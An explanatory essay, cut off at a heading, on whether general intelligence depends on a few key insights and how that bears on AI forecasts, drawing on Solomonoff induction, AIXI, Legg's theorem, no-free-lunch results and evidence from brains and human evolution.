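# Does general intelligence depend on a few key insights, and what does the answer mean for AI forecasts?

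## What does it mean for intelligence to rest on a few insights?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what separates AI systems from people, who can learn almost anything. Some think that a few discoveries would close most of the gap. Others expect progress to come from a long build-up of methods, knowledge and computing power, without a central discovery. The disagreement matters for forecasting because the two views suggest different dates for human-level AI and different amounts of warning before it arrives.

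John McCarthy (1927–2011), the computer scientist who proposed the name "Artificial Intelligence" for a 1956 workshop, gave the first view its best-known form. He said human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan ...". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) quotes him as adding that the Manhattan Project stage would come after the conceptual breakthroughs, and takes him to mean that a compact theory, something like special relativity, could capture the critical parts of intelligence. But his list adds up to 8.7 scientists of the first rank, and more than half of them are Faradays, or experimenters. His colleague Nils Nilsson, in the memoir *John McCarthy* (2012), recalls that McCarthy thought many discoveries and inventions still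 lay ahead.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby instead compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, competent in many situations because it holds many tools (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994, *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*). They pointed out that people own both corkscrews and cups because neither does the other's job well. They argued that choosing a mate and choosing food have different standards of success, so a single all-purpose procedure would have no single measure to work towards. It would also face more combinations of possible actions than it could search in time. Natural selection should therefore favour specialised mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) likened these mechanisms to expert systems, computer programs that hold the rules and concepts of one specialist field.

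A mind made of many specialised parts can still be flexible. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby take up the psychologist William James's nineteenth-century argument that humans are more adaptable than other animals because they have more instincts. The more specialised circuits an animal can link together, the wider the range of problems it can solve. Salamon and colleagues extended this idea to machines, arguing that if human intelligence is a collection of special solutions, AI will probably advance by collecting them too.

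### The terms of the dispute

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including ones the learner was not prepared for. A nurse who moves abroad can use the same brain to learn the language, drive on the other side of the road and play chess. MYCIN, an expert system from 1974, lacked this ability. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than practising doctors, according to McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital or death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level.

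An algorithm is a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step. A shop's cash register follows one when it adds up prices, and many different algorithms would give the same total. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a system uses in training or running. With the same algorithm, the register needs about ten times as many additions for a hundred items as for ten.

In this dispute, an insight is a discovered idea about how to build a learning or reasoning system that takes only a few sentences to state and improves performance across many tasks. Alphabetical order is an everyday analogy. It makes dictionaries, phone books and indexes faster to search, whereas remembering which page has a friend's number helps only with finding that number. A language model is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that training adjusts.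 It first learns to predict text, then usually gets further training to follow instructions, reason and act. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

### Four claims that do not stand or fall together

Someone who says that general intelligence rests on a few insights may mean any of these:

- The core algorithm is short.
- People can understand it.
- Researchers need only a few discoveries to reach it.
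- Those discoveries will come soon, or to a small group.

*Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki entry about this dispute in AI safety, describes similar confusion over its title phrase. Some people use it to mean that progress comes in large lumps, some that intelligence is simple, and some that intelligence is understandable. The same people tend to support all three claims, but progress could come in large lumps even if intelligence isn't simple, and intelligence could be simple without being understandable.

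Shortness is the easiest to define exactly. The mathematicians Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently defined the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that generates it. McCarthy notes that no general method can prove that a given program is the shortest, so in practice people show that a short program exists by writing one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this for a small language model in *microgpt*, published in February 2026. Its 200 lines of Python contain the whole procedure for training and running the model, and Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency."

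Those 200 lines specify how to adjust the network's numbers, but the training text determines what the numbers come to hold. The code also leaves out the efficiency that Karpathy sets aside, without which nobody could train a model large enough to be useful. A short program can also produce many specialized tools. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* reserves the word "compact" for an algorithm that handles many domains without being a bundle of narrow ones, and points out that a system with a short description may still fail that test. It describes one possibility, a general system that generates narrow problem-solvers as it meets new problems. So a system with a brief design can still be a Swiss army knife, although Cosmides and Tooby themselves think that evolution, rather than learning, made most of the tools.

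People may not understand how a program works even if it is short, either. In genetic programming, which McCarthy describes, a computer starts with random programs, combines them and keeps the fittest over a huge number of generations. The resulting program may be short and work very well without its owner knowing why. In lecture slides on human-level AI, McCarthy (2004) allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human performance "without the understanding", even though he spent his career on formal logic, which was meant to supply that understanding. *Secret sauce for intelligence* observes that if human generality has a simple core, evolution found it by blind search.

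Even if people could fully understand the algorithm once they had it, they might need many discoveries to find it. At eight bits a character, a program only 125 characters long is one of 2<sup>1000</sup> possible strings, or roughly 10<sup>301</sup>, and nearly all of the others are useless. Researchers do not search blindly, but a program's length is still a poor guide to how much work it takes to find. Karpathy's file, for example, contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces; a routine that calculates how each number in the network affects the error; a particular network design; and an optimiser, which uses those calculations to change the numbers. Each of these has its own research history, and Karpathy describes the file as the culmination of his decade-long effort to simplify.

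The number of insights needed also depends on when one starts counting. If general intelligence required fifty insights counting from 1956, researchers might need only two more today. They might need none, if they already have all the necessary ideas and lack only compute and engineering.

Knowing that only a few insights are missing would not be enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. McCarthy thought it most likely needed fundamental new ideas, so he refused to predict a date: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." According to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, believed in 2023 that AGI was half a dozen insights away and gave his own effort a 60% chance of initial success by 2030. His count is close to McCarthy's, but he reached a date by also assuming how fast insights arrive, which McCarthy declined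 to do.

Carmack also expected that a small group could develop general intelligence. He was working from home with a handful of staff and $20 million from investors, outside what he called the "groupthink" of universities and large companies. McCarthy's formula only partly supports this expectation, because even if a few people had the ideas, turning them into a working machine could still require an effort a third the size of the Manhattan Project.

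### What Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár inferred

Anna Salamon and Stephen Rayhawk of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and János Kramár, then at Harvard, wrote a short paper on what the intelligibility of intelligence means for forecasting. They define it as the degree to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, rather than from a collection of special-case solutions. They mention general learning algorithms that fit into 100 lines of Python, but these do not settle the question because they would need unlimited computing power and so are not efficient.

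They propose that many disagreements about the future of AI are partly the same disagreement. If intelligibility influences several unknowns at once, evidence about one of them bears on the others. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives even odds to high and low intelligibility. If it is high, she expects a conceptual breakthrough with 80% probability and sudden growth afterwards with 80% probability. If it is low, she gives each 20%, so her overall probability for each starts at 50%. She thinks the two are otherwise unrelated. If a breakthrough then happens, Bayes' rule raises her probability of high intelligibility to 80% and her probability of sudden growth to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), although she has learned nothing directly about growth.

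Salamon and colleagues derive six forecasts from high intelligibility. They give each only about a line, but the reasoning is mostly easy to reconstruct. Two of the forecasts are that human-level AI should come through a conceptual breakthrough and without much warning. A machine that lacks one essential principle may show few of the abilities it will have once that principle is added. With low intelligibility, progress comes from more hardware or from accumulating special-case tricks, and observers can follow that progress as it happens.

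If intelligence is intelligible, we should also expect people who study the brain to see why it works, and build machines on the same principles, before they achieve whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain into software. Cosmides and Tooby quote a relevant comparison by the vision scientist David Marr, that nobody can understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without aerodynamics. Engineers who understand aerodynamics can build a wing without feathers. If intelligence has no equivalent of aerodynamics, AI developers would have to copy the brain's shortcuts without much theory, because the alternative, repeating evolution's search for a brain design, would take an enormous amount of computation.

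Two more forecasts concern what happens past the human level. If intelligence rests on a few insights, superhuman AI systems would have a large advantage over people in designing still more powerful algorithms, because they could get more out of the underlying theory. Intelligence might therefore grow rather suddenly. If improvement instead requires a separate technique for each domain, even a very clever designer has to work through the domains one at a time, so growth should be gradual.

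The remaining forecast is that high intelligibility would make progress abrupt but also easier to control. People might understand intelligence well enough to build transparent systems and demonstrate that AIs far above the human level are safe. With low intelligibility, developers would be working with black boxes too complicated for proofs or advance control.

That pairing is less secure than it looks, because the forecasts depend on different claims among the four. Safety proofs require humans to understand the algorithm, while sudden growth requires only that machines can improve it. A search that found a short algorithm nobody understood would therefore give speed without transparency. Language models are already hard to place on a single scale from intelligible to unintelligible, because a short procedure trains them but researchers can only partly read the learned numbers it produces.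 The forecast of little warning could also be wrong. If the right algorithm is already known but compute is scarce, capability could rise gradually even though the core idea is simple.

To judge how intelligible intelligence is likely to be, Salamon and colleagues looked at mathematical results about learning, animal brains, human culture and the record of AI. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggests fairly high intelligibility, and called this conclusion "extremely preliminary". In 2010 they read the record of AI as mixed, citing both Bayesian networks, a general method for reasoning with probabilities, and PageRank, the special trick Google used to rank web pages. Their six forecasts are more useful as conditional statements than as predictions, because they describe what else to expect if intelligence proves intelligible but do little to settle whether it will.

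Two years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued at length over the number of key insights but did not agree. This leaves open how many insights, if any, still separate existing AI systems from general intelligence, and what dates and probabilities a forecaster should give while nobody knows.

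## Can a general learning algorithm be simple in theory?

If general intelligence rests on a few insights, somebody might be able to write down a short algorithm that can learn almost anything. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), who took part in the 1956 AI workshop, published one in 1964. His method of prediction can be stated in a few sentences and assumes nothing about any particular subject. However, no computer can carry it out exactly, and much of the later theory deals with attempts to turn it into a program that runs.

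### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue. Many other problems can be put in this form, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). For example, an email filter could receive a long sequence of old messages, each followed by "spam" or "not spam", and then a new message. Predicting what comes next would classify the new message.

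Its measure of simplicity is shortest-program length, usually called Kolmogorov complexity. A thousand 9s in a row have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line loop can print them, but a program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain the digits themselves. The procedure then has four steps:

1. List every program whose output begins with the data seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits.
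3. Give each possible next symbol a probability equal to its programs' share of the total weight.
4. When the next symbol arrives, remove the programs that got it wrong and go back to step 3.

The total weight behind some data x is M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−length(p)</sup>, where the sum covers every program p that outputs x and has no unneeded bits at the end. A program's weight is the chance of generating it by tossing a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the chance that a computer running random bits would output x.

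Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight of a 30-bit one. Suppose only three programs fit the data. A 20-bit program outputs 0 next, while a 22-bit program and a 30-bit program both output 1. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of about 80%. If 1 comes next instead, the 20-bit program no longer fits the data, and the 22-bit program, which the method had kept at a lower weight, now has over 99% of the remaining weight.

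It also needs little data to learn. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the sequence. That program never makes a mistake, so it never drops out, and the total weight never falls below 2<sup>−20</sup>. Each time the method gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, the total weight falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times. The probabilities it gives to wrong symbols also add up to no more than 20 × ln 2, or about 14, even if the sequence goes on forever. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that contain some randomness.

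The bound is much looser for complicated data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats a single picture whose complexity is about a million bits. The method may make hundreds of thousands of errors on the first copy, but very few after that. So even a short learning algorithm can have a great deal to learn.

No computer can carry out step 1. The only general way to find out what a program outputs is to run it, and some programs run forever without producing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always identify them in advance. If a computer kept running more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) would rise towards the true value, but nobody could tell how close it was.

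Whether a program is short also depends on the programming language. For any string, somebody could design a language in which a one-symbol program produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that program lengths in two natural programming languages differ by at most the size of a translation program, which matters less as data accumulate. They admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition and that with little data the choice of language can decide the prediction. A designer could therefore build a lot of knowledge about the world into the language and still call the algorithm simple.

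### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines the resulting agent, AIXI, in a single line. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. At each turn, it considers every program that could be its environment and fits everything that has happened so far, and it weights these programs as Solomonoff did. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its life, assuming it will keep choosing the same way.

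Suppose AIXI has one turn left and can pull one of two levers. Two programs fit its experience. In a 20-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In a 23-bit program, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. AIXI gives the shorter program 8 times as much weight, so the average reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 10/9 for the right. AIXI pulls the right lever because its average reward is higher, although it will probably get nothing.

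Hutter lists seven thinkers whose ideas make up AIXI: Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman. That number is close to McCarthy's 8.7, but together the ideas only define a machine, because AIXI relies on the same impossible list of programs as Solomonoff's method. Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

Researchers have built approximations, one of which learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. To make this feasible, its designers replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller class of models, in which the next observation depends on a limited stretch of recent history. This restriction makes the program much less general than the ideal it approximates.

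### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Solomonoff induction and AIXI both ignore running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, dealt with speed directly. His algorithm starts from an exact statement of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides the computer's time between three jobs:

- 10% goes on listing all possible proofs and picking out any that show that some program always gives the right answers within a stated time limit.
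- 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
- 80% goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

Hutter proved that his algorithm's total time is at most 5 times the best provable time limit, plus a multiple of the time it takes to calculate that limit, plus a constant that does not depend on the input. His example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about 2n<sup>3</sup> steps, and Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes a multiple of n<sup>2.81</sup>. If there is an undiscovered, provably correct method that takes only a multiple of n<sup>2</sup> log n steps, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of about 5 of it on large enough tables.

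The constant makes the algorithm useless in practice. The algorithm finds the right proof by going through possible proofs blindly, so the constant doubles with every extra bit of the proof's length. A computer that had performed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>, and would still be working through proofs about a dozen characters long. On any input that people could supply, the constant would be far larger than the rest of the running time.

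A mathematician with an insight can find a fast method without trying every possible proof. Hutter's algorithm has to search through proofs instead, and his theorem treats the time this takes as a constant, which is ignored when comparing running times. So the theorem gives little support to the idea that a simple algorithm could replace a long series of discoveries. Hutter points out that repeated use requires the search only once, and that better theorem-provers might shrink the constant, but building better theorem-provers takes insight too. AIXI has the same problem. Hutter's version limited to programs of up to l bits running for up to t steps needs about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps to choose each action.

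The theorem covers only programs that provably work within a provable time. This restriction is essential because some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in his 1967 speedup theorem. For any program that solves one of these problems, there is a faster one, and the faster programs get longer and longer. If learning about the world were such a problem, there would always be another trick to add, which would support the Swiss-army-knife view. But Blum showed only that such problems exist, and learning about the world may not be one of them.

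With his restriction, Hutter proved nearly the opposite. Apart from constants, a single program is both the fastest and the shortest that provably solves the problem, and longer programs save "at most a finite number of computation steps". But that number can be more steps than anyone could ever run. A long program with built-in knowledge may finish in a second while the short one is still searching.

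### No free lunch

Even unlimited computing power would not let an algorithm learn in every possible world. For example, there are eight sequences of three bits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Each opening pair of bits appears twice, once followed by 0 and once by 1. Any rule that predicts the third bit from the first two is therefore right for four of the eight sequences, whether the rule is "repeat the last bit" or "never repeat the last bit".

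David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, and researchers call such results no free lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a form in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

The result changes if some sequences never occur. If the third bit always matches the first, only 000, 010, 101 and 111 remain. "Copy the first bit" now gets four out of four, "copy the second bit" still gets half, and "guess the opposite of the first bit" gets none. A general method can work only if the world contains regularities and the method's guesses fit them. Salamon and colleagues conclude that a general intelligence useful for many tasks needs a matching "general intelligibility" in those tasks.

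Solomonoff's weights amount to a bet that short programs generate the world. That would be a bad bet if every sequence were equally likely, because fewer than one in a million strings of bits can be shortened by even 21 bits. But Goldblum and colleagues found that they could compress real datasets heavily. They also rearranged tables of data on online advertising clicks and airline delays as pictures and gave them to neural networks designed for vision, which still generalised well. This is good evidence that different subjects share some structure, so that one learner can be useful in many of them, but it doesn't show that a general learner will match a specialised one in every field.

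Some decision theorists object to building the bet into a definition of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt by Hutter and his former student Shane Legg to measure performance across very many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that every scientist relies on a preference of this kind. They also discuss the philosopher David Hume's argument that past success cannot justify this preference without circular reasoning. AI developers don't need to settle the question, because although a learning machine depends on the world being regular, it can benefit from that regularity whether or not anyone can justify expecting it.

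A world with simple laws can still contain a lot to learn. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* suggests that a program that generates the whole universe might need only about 500 bits, enough for the laws of physics, whereas a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where the Earth is. A learner on Earth needs a lot of this local information, even if it works out the laws.

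### Legg's theorem

No computer can run Solomonoff's method, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program that a computer can run is just as general. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data it uses.

His argument starts with any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence. A second program can run this predictor and always output the opposite bit. The predictor is then wrong about every bit, and the second program is only a few instructions longer. So every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. This limit applies only to predictors that learn all such sequences. A program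 that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences, provided they end in an endless run of 0s.

Legg then showed that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful the strongest predictors are. Suppose someone could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor named in it. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which is impossible because a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of about a million bits. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of formal system, such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits of complexity. He concluded that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to be mainly experimental.

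This seems to contradict Solomonoff, whose method is short and learns every sequence that a program can generate. But a computer would need extra information to imitate his method. Legg describes a predictor, hardly bigger than the minimum, that runs every program of up to n bits side by side. Some of these programs get stuck, so the predictor also stores the number of programs that keep producing output forever. Once that many have produced enough, it can ignore the rest. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no procedure can calculate it for every n. Solomonoff's definition refers to all the programs that reproduce the data, so it relies on this information without including it.

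So the bulk of Legg's predictor is a single incompressible number, which is very different from a collection of tools for choosing food, finding a mate and reading faces. His theorem also sets only a minimum program size, so it doesn't show that larger programs are more capable. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes a similar point about mathematical ability, noting that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" would also raise a system's complexity.

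Legg also found that complicated predictors are needed only for sequences that are extremely slow to compute. One fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to generate. By the 300th bit that limit is about 10<sup>90</sup> steps, so the predictor covers any process that a computer could imitate at a reasonable speed. Nobody will ever come across a sequence slow enough to need a more complicated predictor, so for practical purposes a short general learner exists even among computable programs. But before its 101st prediction it may have to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, or more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps in total.

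### Could a short algorithm also be fast?

These results show that general learning has a short ideal definition and that short programs can approach this ideal, but only with an impossible amount of computing. The important question for AI forecasts is whether a short program could learn about our world with a realistic amount.

If one-way functions exist, as is widely assumed, no simple algorithm can efficiently learn to predict the output of every fast program. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, because recovering them from the product is much harder. Modern encryption depends on such functions. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that "universal extrapolation" is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates the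 theorem. Universal extrapolation roughly means efficiently predicting how the output of any fast program with some randomness will continue. It conflicts with one-way functions because a short, fast program can use them to scramble a message, and a learner that quickly found the pattern in any such output could unscramble it.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) calls the assumption that one-way functions do not exist "seemingly implausible". If they do exist, no efficient learner, however long its program, can learn everything that fast programs produce. An efficient general learner would need a world whose patterns are easier to find than the hardest ones fast programs can produce. Our world evidently has many such patterns, because animals and people learn quickly enough to survive, but nobody has described exactly what makes them easy to find.

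Perhaps a practical learner only needs to come close to Solomonoff's ideal. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train neural networks to approximate it, using the output of randomly chosen programs as data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when a predictor differs slightly from the ideal. Averaged over all worlds, weighted as Solomonoff weights them, a small gap adds only a small error. In a particular world of complexity K, however, the added error can be as large as the gap multiplied by 2<sup>K</sup>.

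Their proof uses a predictor with a simple kind of flaw. For example, a predictor might match Solomonoff's exactly, except that after one opening sequence with a probability of one in a million, it guesses at random for the next thousand bits. The flaw increases its expected loss by at most a thousandth of a bit. But in a world that always begins with that sequence, the predictor always makes those thousand random guesses. Any program that reproduces what people observe on Earth is probably long, so the worst-case bound gives little assurance here. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) also warns that Solomonoff's guarantee does not automatically extend to transformers, the networks behind most language models, however general they prove in practice.

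Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff induction to perfect chess. The perfect method is very short to describe. It follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and chooses the best, but no computer could ever finish. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it searched far smaller trees of possible moves and used rules of thumb to judge positions. Its programmers could not tell from the short description of perfect play how many rules of thumb they would need.

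Similarly, an efficient general learning algorithm for our world might need only one or two additions to the ideal, or it might need thousands, and none of these theorems is evidence for either possibility. The human brain is an efficient general learner, and it grew from a genome of limited size.

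## What do brains and evolution suggest?

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types and so holds two bits, which gives the genome a capacity of about 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells (neurons) signal to each other. Storing even one bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

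A full list of connections would be longer still. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated that picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the list would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would fit into about 7 kilobytes, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is far too small to list the human brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing a brain.

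Rules can produce a lot of wiring from very little code. Zador's simplest example is a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which would wire up a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* describes a more realistic process, in which the family tree of dividing cells creates gradients of gene activity across the growing brain that nerve fibres can follow.

But no such rule could put Portuguese vocabulary or the layout of a particular town into the synapses. Wiring that the genome does not determine must come from experience or chance, and only experience can supply knowledge. If even a thousandth of an adult brain's 12.5 terabytes holds useful information, over 90% of that information must be learned.

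*Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* uses the same numbers to argue instead that the brain must be much simpler than a complete map of its connections would suggest, because nothing can be more complex than the program and data that build it. This is a good argument about a newborn's brain, but it is weaker for an adult's, because the data that build an adult's brain include years of experience.

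The size of the genome sets only a loose upper limit on the length of the brain's design. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes is about 19 million lines of code, compared with 200 lines for Karpathy's small language model. The true figure must be lower, because the same genome also builds the rest of the body and much of it may do nothing useful (the marbled lungfish's genome is over 40 times as long as ours). But even a thousandth of the genome would be 19,000 lines, which leaves room for many separate tricks.

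A short design can still be hard to find. Zador describes evolution as a learning process that has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. All that testing could have produced a few thousand well-chosen settings, and AI researchers would have to find their own substitutes for them.

### One algorithm, repeated?

The neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, occupies 85% of the human brain, according to *Mapping the Matrix* (Douglas and Martin, 2007). Some of its areas deal with vision, others with hearing, movement or language. *How uniform is the neocortex?* gives two possible explanations for these differences. The areas may do fundamentally different things, which evolution added over hundreds of millions of years. Or they may all process information in the same way and differ mainly in what information they receive, as the neuroscientist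 Vernon Mountcastle suggested in 1978.

Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain theory, popularized the second idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He credited Mountcastle with discovering a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar "processing" function, and that "algorithm" was Hawkins's word. The difference matters because two brain areas could process information in broadly similar ways without one short program describing both.

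The neocortex seems to consist of repeating units with the same types of neurons connected in the same pattern. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* also cites experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex, which then seemed to turn into visual cortex. This would be surprising if the auditory cortex contained only tools for analysing sound.

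Many neuroscientists are not convinced that the cortex repeats a single circuit. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The Atoms of Neural Computation*, found no consensus that such a circuit exists, and little evidence that a uniform design could explain everything the cortex does. In *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk from the brains-and-machines research centre CBMM, the speaker argues against both a universal circuit and a universal learning rule, but admits that the cortex is surprisingly uniform across areas and species. Even supporters are still revising their theories, and Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, offered a new account of the long-range connections between parts of the brain.

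Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends a qualified version of uniformity in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He accepts that areas of the cortex differ in their number of layers, cell shapes and wiring, but thinks these differences are like different settings of one learning algorithm. As evidence, he points out that the older three-layer cortex shades gradually into the six-layer kind. A programmer can enlarge a neural network step by step and have a working network at every stage, but cannot turn a sorting program into an unrelated program this way. This is a reasonable argument for a shared algorithm, though the settings could still contain much of what makes each area useful.

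### Byrnes's case for a simple core

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered. He also thinks language models lack it and that a small group may find it suddenly. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, offers the human brain as proof that it exists. His premises, in order, are:

1. The cortex is more or less a uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and it is the main source of human intelligence.
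2. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome.
3. Not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and humans.
4. A single brain design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.
5. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories disagree about what its layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys. A correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that does what the cortex does.

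The first four premises support the claim that a general learner with a design of limited size exists. Only the fifth supports the claim that this design is undiscovered, so someone could accept the first four and still think AI researchers already have the main idea.

The fourth premise is a serious problem for the Swiss-army-knife view, since natural selection cannot have supplied a tool for rocket design. Salamon and colleagues suggest that many specialised abilities might still approximate a general one, because people use old abilities in place of missing ones, for example by picturing an abstract problem as objects in space. Such substitution would explain why we see and navigate so well but struggle with long mental arithmetic.

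A "simple(ish)" algorithm could still depend on many separate insights. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader imagined that the brain relies on 20 different innovations, each hard to discover, and pointed out that the genome certainly has room for that many. Another argued that evolution probably built the brain's algorithm out of many separately useful parts, because it works by small changes that each have to be useful, though one part might still provide most of the value. Byrnes replied that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. But his premises are consistent with either one missing idea or 20, and a forecaster who expects one idea per decade would predict a wait of about 10 years in the first case and 200 in the second.

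Byrnes argues that a much better learning algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies are rarely delayed for many years by the lack of a breakthrough that could have come earlier. But he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He adds that many mathematical proofs took a lot of work to find but look elegant in hindsight.

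### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Vertebrates are about 500 million years old, so the two lineages have evolved separately for little more than 1% of vertebrate history. In that time, humans developed mental abilities that chimpanzees lack, including those needed to reach the Moon. If every new mental ability needed its own long period of evolution, there would hardly have been time for all of these to develop.

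Salamon and colleagues argue that if intelligence follows from simple principles, evolution might increase it quickly by adding more copies of existing brain structures, as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. If intelligence is instead a collection of special tricks, no small mutation should help much. They compare this to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the thousands of numbers in the second.

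One explanation of the human advantage is a larger brain of the same design. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and a commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar suggestion about rats. Zador also notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old. The changes since then may have been practical ones, such as growing enough blood vessels to supply a bigger brain with oxygen, whereas an AI researcher can enlarge a model by changing one number and buying more chips. If this explanation is right, the chimpanzee comparison is evidence for the power of scale, and any important insights came much earlier.

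Language and culture could also explain the gap between chimpanzees and modern people. *Homo sapiens* is a few hundred thousand years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so most of the visible difference appeared without a new brain design. Byrnes takes this as a sign of how general the design is. But modern people also build on the accumulated work of billions of others, and a person who grew up alone in a forest would look much less impressive beside a chimpanzee.

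Salamon and colleagues list the scientific method and market economics as simple cultural innovations that made human communities much more capable, but they also list potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals, which people had to discover one by one. So the crucial change in our ancestors may have been fairly narrow, such as a better ability to learn from each other, and their general competence may have come from what they then passed on.

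These explanations can both be true, since a larger brain may have made language possible. Either way, the short time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split is good evidence that a brain like a chimpanzee's needed few changes to reach human intelligence. We can't infer from it how many changes it took to evolve a brain like a chimpanzee's.

### Brain size and separate evolution

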